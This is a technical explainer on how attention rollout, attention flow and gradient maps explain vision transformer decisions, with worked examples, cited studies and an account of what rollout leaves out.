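# Attention rollout and gradient explanations in vision transformers: do attention maps reveal how a model integrates visual evidence?

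## What do attention maps and gradient maps measure in a vision transformer?

A vision transformer is a neural network for images. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes information between the patches over a series of layers through an operation called attention. To see which parts of a picture mattered to the model, researchers usually draw a heat map over it, commonly an attention map or a gradient map. An attention map shows the weights the model used to mix information between patches. A gradient map shows how the score for one class, such as "dog", responds to small changes in the picture.

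Attention maps and gradient maps can differ for the same image. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied seven explanation methods to a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. On one malignant scan, every map built from the gradient of a single class score highlighted the lesion. Attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers into one map, was more dispersed. Highlighting the lesion does not make the gradient maps a better description of the model, though a radiologist would probably find them more reassuring. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and it may not have used the lesion at all.

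In 2022, researchers trained vision transformers to classify images while also matching their gradient maps to maps of the regions people find useful for recognising an object. This training, called harmonization, changed the gradient maps a great deal, but the agreement between attention rollout and the human maps stayed almost the same. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.38 for the harmonized model and 0.393 for the ordinary one, and suggests that the training affected how the model integrates visual information into a decision rather than how it allocates attention. Whether the correlations support that interpretation depends on what attention rollout and gradient maps each measure, and so on how the model gets from pixels to a class.

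### From pixels to a class score

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. Its ViT-B/16 model ("B" for the base size, 16 for the width of a patch in pixels) is still often used to test explanation methods. Given a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a dog on grass, the model cuts the image into 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear projection turns into a vector that also has 768 entries. The model then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position, and the sum is called a patch token.

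The model adds a class token, written [CLS], in front of the 196 patch tokens. This token starts out the same for every image and corresponds to no pixels. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, attention first mixes information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately.

The attention step comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed the transformer for machine translation:

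Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer uses learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are the stacks of these vectors for all 197 tokens. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The model divides each dot product by √d, where d is the length of a query or key. In ViT-B/16, d is 64, so the divisor is 8. Without this scaling, large products would push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish. The softmax exponentiates the scaled scores in each row and divides them by the sum of the exponentials, which gives attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Each row holds the weights that one token gives to all tokens, including itself. Multiplying by V gives each token the sum of the value vectors, weighted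 by its row.

In every layer, ViT-B/16 performs this operation in parallel in 12 "heads", each with its own learned matrices, then joins the results and projects them back to 768 entries. Across the model's 12 layers, one photograph produces 144 attention matrices of 197 by 197, or about 5.6 million weights. An attention map reduces these weights to far fewer values. The simplest kind, raw attention, takes the class token's row in the last layer, averages it over the heads, and arranges the 196 patch weights in a 14 by 14 grid.

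Residual connections add the outputs of the attention step and the feed-forward network to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so a token retains much of its own content even when it attends to other tokens. The feed-forward network expands the vector's 768 entries to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and compresses them back to 768. After the last layer, a linear classifier computes one score per class from the class token alone, with 1,000 classes for the standard ImageNet collection of photographs. The patch tokens therefore affect the scores only through the information that attention has passed from them to the class token.

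### How much a token takes, and what it takes

In the attention formula, the match between queries and keys sets how much a token takes from each of the others, while the values set what it takes. The weight on a patch can therefore differ greatly from the patch's effect on the output. In an invented example with three patches, the class token's query matches the grass best, the dog's head second and the sky least. A single number stands for each value vector and gives the amount it would add to the "dog" score.

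| Patch | Scaled query-key score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| Head | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Sky | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |

An attention map of this layer would show the grass brightest, even though only the head contributes to the output. If training had instead given the grass a value of 2 and the head a value of 0, the attention map would be the same, but the output would be 1.33 and come entirely from the grass.

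For this reason, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, called it "myopic" to reduce an attention head to its weights. The same objection applies to the rest of the network, since the weights don't show what the feed-forward layers or the classifier do with the information they receive.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, point out that rollout uses the same attention matrices that route information when the model runs, although the model never averages its heads or multiplies its layers together as rollout does. The map shows where information could have flowed from, and in what proportions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded from such maps that their model attends to image regions relevant to the class, but the maps alone cannot establish the stronger claim that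 those regions produced the classification.

### How the score responds to the pixels

The plain gradient map starts from the other end. If F_c(x) is the score of class c for image x, the map is the absolute value of its derivative with respect to the input, in the notation of Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*:

M_c(x) = |∂F_c(x) / ∂x|

Suppose raising one colour value of one pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" score from 7.20 to 7.23. The derivative of the score with respect to that value is about 3. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 such values, and one backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all of them. The gradient map shows a single number for each pixel, obtained from its three colour derivatives, for instance by keeping the largest.

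The derivative runs back through every operation between the pixel and the score. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) observe in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* that this includes the non-linear steps and the classifier, which rollout ignores. The derivative also runs through both parts of the attention formula. In the three-patch example, the grass contributes nothing, but a small rise in its query-key score would take weight away from the head and lower the output by about a third of that rise. The same rise for the head would increase the output by slightly more than a third. A gradient map can therefore highlight the grass as well as the head. The sign of the derivative would distinguish the two cases, but the plain map takes the absolute value, which discards the sign.

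Gradients measure local sensitivity, which is not necessarily causal contribution, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026). For example, if an image clearly shows a dog, the model's dog score may have levelled off, so that slight changes to the head barely affect it even though painting over the head would lower it.

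Attention rollout and plain gradient maps are defined so differently that they need not look alike, and on average they do not. Nishankar and colleagues computed both for the same ViT-B/16 on 1,000 photographs and measured how concentrated each map was, with higher scores meaning that fewer places hold most of the weight. The gradient map scored 0.640 and rollout 0.126. The researchers warn that coarseness alone can raise a map's score, but rollout is the coarser map here, so that bias would shrink the difference and cannot explain it.

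### Maps for a class and maps for an image

Computing a gradient map requires choosing a class, because the model has a separate score to differentiate for each one. The map is therefore class-specific, meaning that it depends on the class being explained. Raw attention and rollout are class-agnostic, meaning that they give the same map for every class. They use only attention weights, which the model computes before it applies the classifier.

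The difference is clearest in pictures with more than one object. For a photograph of a meal, *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) shows gradient-weighted rollout highlighting the rice when the class is rice and the noodles when the class is noodles. Ordinary rollout would give the same map for both. This matters less when there is only one object. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses both kinds of rollout on bird photographs, and justifies the ordinary, class-agnostic kind by noting that each picture contains only one labelled bird.

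A method can use the chosen class in its formula and still produce similar maps for different classes. Chefer and colleagues found this in several methods that trace gradients all the way back to the input, apparently because the most conspicuous parts of the image dominate every map.

### A faithful map and a map people agree with

A map is faithful to the degree that it identifies what the model's output depends on. Poolpol and colleagues say that an ideal map should mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. The usual test removes the highest-ranked patches first and records how fast the model's confidence in the class falls. Jia and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a stated test procedure, because the ranking of methods can change with how the test blanks out pixels.

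Agreement with people is a different property, and it can be tested without intervening on the model, by comparing the map with a record of what people look at or find informative. The human maps in the harmonization experiment mark the regions useful for recognising the object. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) instead compares model maps with the density of human gaze, measured by eye-tracking. It also compares models with one another, since two models can agree closely while both differ from people.

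A map can be faithful to the model and still disagree with people. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise dogs by the grass around them. A faithful map would highlight the grass, whereas people would mark the head. A map that highlighted the head would score well with people but mislead them about the model. Eshghi and colleagues likewise note that a faithful map can expose an unwanted shortcut. Low agreement with people therefore has at least two possible causes, which the agreement score alone cannot distinguish: the model may rely on evidence that people would not use, or the map may fail to find the evidence the model relies on.

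### Comparing two maps by rank

Attention weights and derivatives have no common unit, so researchers often compare maps by the order in which they rank the parts of an image. The Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, does this. One ranks the n parts in each map, takes the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each part, and computes, if there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a model's map ranks five regions as grass, head, ears, legs, sky, while people rank them head, ears, legs, grass, sky. The two rankings place the grass three ranks apart, the head, ears and legs one rank apart each, and the sky at the same rank. The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 12)/(5 × 24) = 0.4. Apart from the grass, which the map ranks first and people rank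 fourth, the regions are in the same order.

Because ρ gives equal weight to the whole list, some comparisons also count the top entries that two methods share. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) reports this count for transformers whose inputs are 72 variables rather than images. Rollout and a gradient-based method shared two to five of their top six variables, depending on the training run.

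Rank correlation can also test how class-specific a method is. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) compared each method's map for the predicted class with its map for the runner-up, over 800 ImageNet photographs. Rollout's class sensitivity was 0.000 at all four model sizes because its two maps are identical. Their printed formula, 1 − ρ/2, would give 0.5 for identical maps, but the reported zeros fit (1 − ρ)/2. The method of Chefer and colleagues, which uses gradients and is designed to be class-specific, scored only 0.027 on the base-size model. If they used (1 − ρ)/2, that method's maps for the two classes had an average rank correlation of about 0.95.

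## How is attention rollout computed?

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced attention rollout for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They wanted to estimate, from attention weights alone, how much each input word contributes to a token in a later layer. In the first layer, the weights give this directly because each token still represents a single input. After that, each token's vector contains content from several inputs, and the next layer mixes these vectors again. A large weight in the last layer of a vision transformer therefore shows only that the class token takes much from the token at one position. Much of that token's content may already have come from patches elsewhere in the image.

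Abnar and Zuidema trained a small language model in which the attention patterns were distinct only in the first few layers, and the weights were almost uniform above the third. They suggest that tokens in higher layers may all carry similar information. Rollout follows the weights back from the last layer to the input rather than averaging them over the layers, which Chefer and colleagues say blurs the signal and ignores the layers' different roles.

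### The algorithm

For one image and ViT-B/16, the calculation has six steps:

1. Run the model once and record the attention weights of all 12 heads in all 12 layers.
2. In each layer, average the heads into a single 197 by 197 matrix, W.
3. Mix each W with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
4. Multiply the 12 results, always with the later layer on the left: R = A₁₂A₁₁ ⋯ A₂A₁.
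5. Take the class token's row of R, drop the class token's own entry, and arrange the other 196 numbers in the 14 by 14 patch grid.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale the values for display.

The third step accounts for the residual connections. Abnar and Zuidema write a layer's output as V + WV, where V is the stack of token vectors. This equals (W + I)V. Each row of W + I adds up to 2, so they halve the matrix to bring the sum back to 1. The equal split between old and new content comes from this simplified algebra, not from measuring the model.

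The order of multiplication in the fourth step matters because the columns of A₂ and the rows of A₁ both correspond to layer 1's output tokens. The reversed product would describe a network that runs its last layer first.

### A worked example

In a small example, a model has two layers and three tokens: the class token and two patches, P1 and P2. The calculation uses only the class token's row from layer 2.

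| Row | Attention weights W (CLS, P1, P2) | A = 0.5W + 0.5I |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, P1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, P2 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.7 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |

The class token's row of the product is a weighted sum of the three rows of layer 1, with the weights from layer 2:

0.6 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) + 0.3 × (0.05, 0.25, 0.7) = (0.38, 0.345, 0.275)

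Raw attention in the last layer gives P2 three times the weight of P1, but rollout gives P1 the higher score, 0.345 to 0.275. The order reverses because the class token had already taken a lot of content from P1 in layer 1 and kept it through the residual connection, and because the token at P2 had also absorbed content from P1 before the class token attended to it.

### A sum over all paths

Each entry of R adds up every route by which content could pass from an input to the final token. The weight of one route is the product of the weights along it. In the example, three routes lead from P1 to the final class token:

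- through the class token, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- through P1 itself, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- through P2, 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075

Their sum is 0.345. In ViT-B/16, each patch has 197¹¹ (about 1.7 × 10²⁵) such routes to the final class token, but matrix multiplication gives the total without listing them.

One can also sort the routes by the layers in which they use attention rather than the residual connection. For two layers the product expands to

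A₂A₁ = ¼ (I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁)

The last term covers content that passes through attention twice. Without it, P1 and P2 would tie at 0.2 in the worked example, so it determines their order. The term can matter less in a real model. *From Transformer to Biology* (2024) applies this expansion to a two-layer transformer for the game Pac-Man and reports that the double-attention term was small in every sample and that leaving it out hardly changed the rollout.

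With 12 layers there are 4,096 terms, each with the same total weight. Only one of them consists of the last layer's attention alone. About 85% of the weight belongs to terms that pass through attention in four to eight layers. The rollout of a deep model therefore mostly reflects repeated mixing across layers, and the raw attention of any single layer has little direct influence on it.

The entries in each row of R still add up to 1. This is true of every row of A, and each row of A₂A₁ is a weighted average of the rows of A₁, with weights that add up to 1. The same argument applies to each further layer. The resulting scores therefore form a distribution over the tokens, as noted in the documentation of PyHealth, a software library for medical data. They can be read as shares, at least until the class token's entry is removed. In the example, the scores of the two patches then add up to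 only 0.62.

Repeated averaging also makes the rows of the product more alike, an effect that *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* analyses using the Dobrushin coefficient. This coefficient is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows of a matrix. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some two rows have no overlap. For the layer 1 matrix A in the example, it is 0.65. The coefficient of a product cannot exceed the product of the coefficients, so 12 layers with 0.65 each would bring it below 0.006. The rows would then be almost the same, and the class token's map would hardly differ from any patch token's map.

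Such a bound does not guarantee convergence in every model, since a layer's coefficient can be close to 1. In that study's transformers, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows did become more alike with depth. The researchers stress that this convergence alone is no evidence of learning, because multiplying such matrices tends to produce it anyway. The trained models did differ from randomly initialized ones in what their rows converged to.

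### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, which starts from the same matrices A. It treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe between a token and one in the layer below. An input's score is the most that can flow between it and the final class token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so its weight is the smallest weight along it rather than the product of those weights. Routes that share a pipe also share its capacity, so the method needs a maximum-flow algorithm from graph theory.

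In the worked example, no two routes to the same input share a pipe, so simple addition is enough. P1 scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.65, and P2 scores 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.45. The order is the same as in the rollout. With the class token's own 0.70, the scores add up to 1.80, so they are not shares of a whole. This is because the method computes each maximum separately. In the sentences Abnar and Zuidema analyzed, flow spread its weight over a set of highly attended words, while rollout was more focused.

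Flow takes far more computation than rollout. For a model with d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema put the computation on the order of d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow. With the 12 layers and 197 tokens of ViT-B/16, these expressions come to about 466,000 for rollout and 217 billion for flow. The rollout figure matches a calculation that carries only the class token's row through the layers. Multiplying the full matrices takes longer. According to *AtMan* (2023), flow is too computationally demanding for large language models, and Chefer and colleagues had already had difficulties with it on smaller BERT models.

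The main attraction of attention flow is theoretical. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, compared rollout and flow with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff among players according to their average contribution. They proved that attention flows are Shapley values if all the players are tokens of the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. Rollout scores cannot be Shapley values. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends the result to transformers with both an encoder and a decoder. The payoff in these proofs is measured on the attention graph, so the guarantee of a fair division applies to flow, not to the model's class score.

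Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found a gap in the argument. When a single flow runs to all inputs at once, many different flows can reach the same maximum. In the worked example, the maximum flow out of the final class token is 1, and P1's share can be anything from 0 to 0.65 without lowering that total. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty term that selects one solution, and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values.

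### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task in which a model reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. They trained a transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads, which reached an accuracy of 0.96. They used 2,000 test sentences.

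As a reference, they replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these changes and the class token's attention scores. A second comparison used the gradient with respect to the input in place of word removal. For a third, they took DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, after training it to classify the sentiment of sentences. The correlations for the last layer were:

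| Model and reference | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, word removal | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, input gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, input gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, rollout was clearly better than the last layer's raw attention at finding the words whose removal mattered. The improvement was smaller when gradients were the reference. Results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.39 in the first two rows.

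This comparison favours rollout because it uses raw attention from the last layer. Raw attention in the first layer had a correlation of 0.69 with word removal and 0.53 with gradients, almost the same as rollout through all six layers, so the test does not show a benefit from combining layers over using the first layer alone. The first-layer result fits the account of mixing, since weights in that layer still refer to single words.

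In the first layer, rollout's correlation with word removal was only 0.32, although rollout there differs from raw attention only by the identity matrix. Adding the identity raises the class token's own entry but doesn't change the order of the words, so the ranking appears to have included the class token, and its high rank lowered the correlation. Image maps avoid this problem because they drop that entry.

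On DistilBERT, the scores from all three methods were almost unrelated to the gradients. Abnar and Zuidema note that rollout and flow were slightly better than raw attention. But they used only 100 sentences for this model, and with a standard deviation of about 0.2, differences of 0.04 or 0.05 could be due to chance. They did not report word removal for DistilBERT, so it is unclear whether the attention scores failed or the gradients were a poor reference.

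They also looked at how BERT fills in a masked pronoun. Rollout and flow both matched the model's choice between "his" and "her" in a sentence about an author who talks to Sara, but only flow did in a sentence about Mary and John. Overall, they judged flow more reliable but advised caution with both methods because of the many simplifying assumptions involved.

### Choices in the code

Later software often departs from the original method, for example in how it combines the heads. Suppose one head gives a patch a weight of 0.5 and another gives it 0.01, while both give a second patch 0.2. The maximum keeps whatever any one head attends to strongly, so it ranks the first patch higher, as does the average. The minimum keeps only what all heads attend to, so it ranks the second patch higher. *GMAR* (2025) argues that a plain average overlooks differences in the importance of heads, and uses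 gradients to weight the heads instead.

Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity. They also describe a single-head version, which uses that head's weights in the layer of interest and combines all heads in the layers below. Following one head through the whole network would make little sense because the model mixes the heads' outputs after each attention step.

Another common change is to set the lowest weights in each layer to zero before multiplying. Jacob Gildenblat's vit-explain package popularized this option. He writes in its documentation, *Explainability for Vision Transformers* (Ecosyste.ms), that the minimum, or the maximum combined with discarding, seems to work better than the average. His evidence is a handful of example pictures. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) uses his package and discards 80% of the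 weights, which makes the maps crisper and easier to read. None of these examples shows that crisper maps are more faithful.

A demonstration program on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, discards 90% of the attention weights by default. In one layer of ViT-B/16, this leaves about 3,900 of 38,809 weights, or 20 per row on average. The program applies the cut to the whole matrix, so a token that spreads its attention evenly can lose nearly all of its weights, while a token with concentrated attention keeps its largest ones.

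After weights are discarded, the rows no longer add up to 1, so the code has to rescale them. The Hugging Face program divides each *column* by the sum of the row with the same number, instead of dividing each row by its own sum. With averaged heads and no discarding, all the sums are 1 and the error has no effect. With the default settings, the error inflates the scores of patches whose own rows lost the most weight. The code in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) rescales the rows correctly.

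The InterpretDL software library also lets the user choose the first layer to include in the product. Starting at a later layer leaves out the mixing in earlier layers, so tokens that already combine information from several patches are shown on the map as if each were still a single patch.

The final rescaling affects only the appearance of the map. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) enlarges the 14 by 14 grid by interpolation and stretches the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Gosthipaty and Paul divide by the highest value. In the worked example, the same rollout score for P2 would become 0 under the first rule and 0.80 under the second. Neither rule changes the order of the patches, so a rank correlation with a human map stays the same. The treatment of heads and low weights can change the order, so alignment scores from different rollout code are not strictly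 comparable.

### From sentences to images

Within months, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied rollout to images, drawing maps for ViT-L/16, a larger model than ViT-B/16. The method needed no adaptation, since patch tokens take the place of words and the model already has a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the procedure in three sentences, which mention the averaging and the multiplication but not the identity matrix. Without the identity matrix, the worked example would give (0.12, 0.58, 0.30), and P1's lead over P2 would be four times as large. They showed the maps as illustrations and did not repeat the word-removal test with patches.

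Researchers have since also used rollout in training. Rollout consists only of averages, sums and products, so one can compute how the map would change with the model's parameters. In *Co-Annotator*, Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer to classify retinal scans while matching its rollout, on a 32 by 32 grid of patches, to where experts had looked. This training acts directly on the attention weights, whereas harmonization acts on the gradient maps.

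The standard method needs a class token and square attention matrices of the same size in every layer, so models with a slightly different layout need small changes. The distilled version of DeiT, a vision transformer that learns partly from another network, has two extra tokens, and Gosthipaty and Paul's code drops both. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a vision transformer can classify about as well from the average of its patch tokens as from a class token. A model that uses the average has no class-token row to read, but one can average the rows of all patches instead. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* does the equivalent by summing each column.

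Many later architectures rule the recipe out altogether. Nishankar and colleagues tested seven transformer-based vision models and could compute rollout for only one, ViT-B/16. None of the others has a global class token, and their attention differs as well:

- Swin restricts attention to local windows that shift between layers.
- PVT-v2 reduces the number of keys and values, so its attention matrices are not square.
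- MaxViT alternates between attention within small blocks and attention across a sparse grid.
- MobileViT combines attention with convolutions, which pass information between neighbouring positions without any attention weights.
- EfficientViT, tested in two sizes, replaces the softmax with a linear form of attention.

Jia and colleagues likewise left Swin out of their rollout tests. The multiplication fails if the number of tokens changes. For example, if a model merges each group of four neighbouring tokens, 196 tokens become 49, and a 49 by 49 matrix cannot be multiplied by a 196 by 196 matrix. The OpenXAI Project's rollout code checks for equal sizes before it starts.

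In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema expected this to bias rollout towards the start of the input and advised correcting for it. *AtMan* reports a test of rollout on a generative model that takes both images and text. The maps had large artefacts at the last two image patches rather than the first, and the researchers suspect that the same restriction on attention caused them. In a test of locating objects in photographs, rollout reached a mean average precision of 43.6, against 65.5 for the researchers' own method, which changes the attention weights and measures the effect on the output.

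## What does attention rollout leave out?

Attention rollout uses only the attention weights, averaged over the heads. It leaves out the value vectors, the output projection, the differences between heads, the feed-forward layers and normalisation. It also ignores the sign of each contribution and the class being explained. It uses a constant of one half instead of the true size of the residual stream, the vector each token carries from layer to layer.

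### The same weights with different evidence

A model with a single layer shows how much this can matter. Suppose the class token gives patch P1 a weight of 0.7 and patch P2 a weight of 0.3. The score for "dog" is the sum of each weight times the projection of that patch's value vector on the class direction. The class direction is the list of classifier weights for "dog", and the projection is the amount the value vector would add to the dog score at full weight. Three models have the same attention but different projections:

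| Projections (P1, P2) | From P1 | From P2 | Dog score | Rollout (P1, P2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35, 0.15 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35, 0.15 |
| 1, −1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35, 0.15 |

In the first model, all the evidence comes from P1, and in the second, all of it comes from P2. In the third, P2's contribution lowers the class score from 0.7 to 0.4. Rollout gives the same result for all three models. It assigns each patch half of its attention weight and assigns the other half of the total to the class token. Rollout also cannot show that P2's contribution is negative, because sums and products of attention weights are never below zero.

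The three rows could also describe three classes in one model, since the same value vectors have a different projection on each class direction.

A model's use of evidence can therefore change while its rollout does not. This is less likely in a deeper model. Changing the values in layer 5 changes the tokens that enter layer 6, which usually changes the attention weights there. The rollout is certain to stay the same only if the change comes after the model computes its last attention weights, for example in the last layer's values or feed-forward network, or in the classifier. An earlier change might also have little effect on the rollout, but that has to be measured.

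### Values, heads and feed-forward layers

Trained models do pair large weights with small vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured this in the language model BERT, using the length of each value vector after the output projection, the matrix that maps a head's result back to the full token size. For the special token that separates passages of text, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69. This token receives a lot of attention but contributes little to the result. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so large weights did not usually come with small vectors.

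*Focus Matters* (2026), a study of the vision encoders that supply images to language models, compares the attention that low-attention tokens receive with what they contribute through their values. It reports that these tokens have more influence than their small weights suggest. A dark patch on a rollout map may therefore matter more than it seems.

Averaging the heads can hide which patch supplied the evidence, even if every weight is correct. Suppose one head gives P1 a weight of 0.9 and P2 a weight of 0.1, and a second head does the reverse. Each patch's average weight is 0.5. If only the first head's values affect the dog score, P1 contributes nine times as much as P2.

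The feed-forward layers don't move information between patches, but they can make the effect of one patch depend on another. For example, a unit might respond only when the class token contains signs of both ears and a snout. If its output is max(0, ears + snout − 1), it outputs 1 when both signs have the value 1. Removing either sign lowers the output to 0, so each has an effect of 1 and the two effects add up to 2. Rollout divides a fixed total of 1 among the tokens and cannot represent this dependence.

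Normalisation also makes a patch's effect depend on what else the token contains. A standard vision transformer rescales every token to a common spread before each attention step, each feed-forward network and the classifier. A simplified version of this divides each vector by its length. A class token with 3 units in the dog direction and 4 in an unrelated one has length 5, so its dog component becomes 3/5 = 0.6, whereas without the 4 unrelated units it would be 1. A patch that supplied those 4 units would therefore lower the dog score, even though its own projection on the dog direction is zero.

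### The assumed half

In every layer, rollout gives equal weight to a token's existing content and the content it takes in through attention. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* by splitting each token's output exactly into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself. Their mixing ratio is the length of the part from other tokens divided by the sum of both lengths. Rollout's formula implies an average ratio of 48.6% for BERT-base, a little under half because tokens also attend to themselves. The measured ratio was 22.3% when the analysis included the residual connection, and 18.8% when it also included normalisation. With both included, the ratio for RoBERTa-base, a related model, was 16.2%.

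These are language models, and BERT normalises after the attention step, whereas a vision transformer normalises before it, so the percentages may not carry over to vision transformers. In a 12-layer model, the standard equal split between attention and the residual connection gives 7% of the rollout's weight to terms that pass through attention in at most three layers. If attention's share were 0.2 in every layer, those terms would hold 79%. The standard formula would greatly exaggerate repeated mixing, and the map would be more spread out than the model's real exchange of information.

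No single constant can correctly weight the residual connection against attention throughout a vision transformer. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the length of the vector carried by the residual connection with the length of the vector added by each attention or feed-forward step. In the first half of a ViT-B/16, the class token mostly kept its old content, while the patch tokens took in much new content. The pattern reversed in the second half. For the class token, rollout therefore gives early attention too much weight relative to late attention. Some models also depart from rollout's equal weighting by design. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, multiplies what each step adds by learned factors (Rola, 2026, *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*).

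### Rows that converge

The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far repeated averaging has made the rows of a matrix alike, and is 0 when they are all the same. In the age-prediction transformers of *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, the rollout's coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20. Yet the models explained between 68% and 70% of the variance in age at every depth, so the near-identical rows of the deeper models' rollouts did not reflect any loss of useful information.

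No single layer can produce this effect, because each factor is half identity matrix and its coefficient cannot fall below about 0.497 with 197 tokens. Convergence may be faster with a trained model's matrices than with arbitrary ones of this form. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) multiplied attention matrices without the averaging used in rollout's defence against collapse, and found that products of matrices from a trained transformer approached identical rows sooner than products of random ones.

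The proposed explanation is that similar tokens produce similar attention rows, which make the tokens even more similar. The identity matrices in rollout slow this process but don't stop it.

Once the rows are nearly the same, the class token's map shows how much every token receives from each patch. The common row can still favour some inputs, so the map need not be flat. In the age-prediction models, the summed absolute difference between the common row and a uniform one was about 0.15 after training and 0.018 before it. But the map becomes insensitive to the last layer. Suppose the rollout through the first 11 layers has a coefficient of 0.05. Even if the class token redirected all its attention in layer 12, at most 2.5% of the rollout's weight would move, because half of the last factor is fixed and the other half averages rows that barely differ. Patches with close scores could still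 swap ranks.

Rola computed the coefficient for the patch tokens of three DINOv2 models, using rollouts averaged over 512 images. It was 0.093 for the small model, 0.075 for the base model and 0.0022 for the large one, which has 24 layers. Averaging over images lowers the coefficient, so the rows for a single image probably differ more than this. People use the large model's patch tokens to label individual pixels and to estimate depth, so the tokens are still distinct, even though the model's coefficient, taken literally, would mean they were almost interchangeable. Raghu and colleagues likewise found that patch tokens in the final block of a vision transformer were still most similar to the image at their own position. The parts of the network that rollout omits must keep the tokens distinct.

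### Patches that store global information

Rollout also relies on each patch token continuing to represent its own part of the image, apart from what it takes in through attention. But Darcet and colleagues (2024) found that vision transformers use a few patch tokens, mostly in uninformative background, to store information about the whole image. These tokens have unusually long vectors and receive a lot of attention. A bright spot over empty sky in a rollout map may therefore reflect this stored information rather than the sky itself.

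Attention rollout, which traces the weights back through the layers, corrects this only in part. If the token at a sky patch takes in a lot of content in layer 6, rollout still attributes at least half of the result to the token's earlier content. The true share could be far smaller because the added vector is long. Rollout also leaves out the content that the feed-forward network adds.

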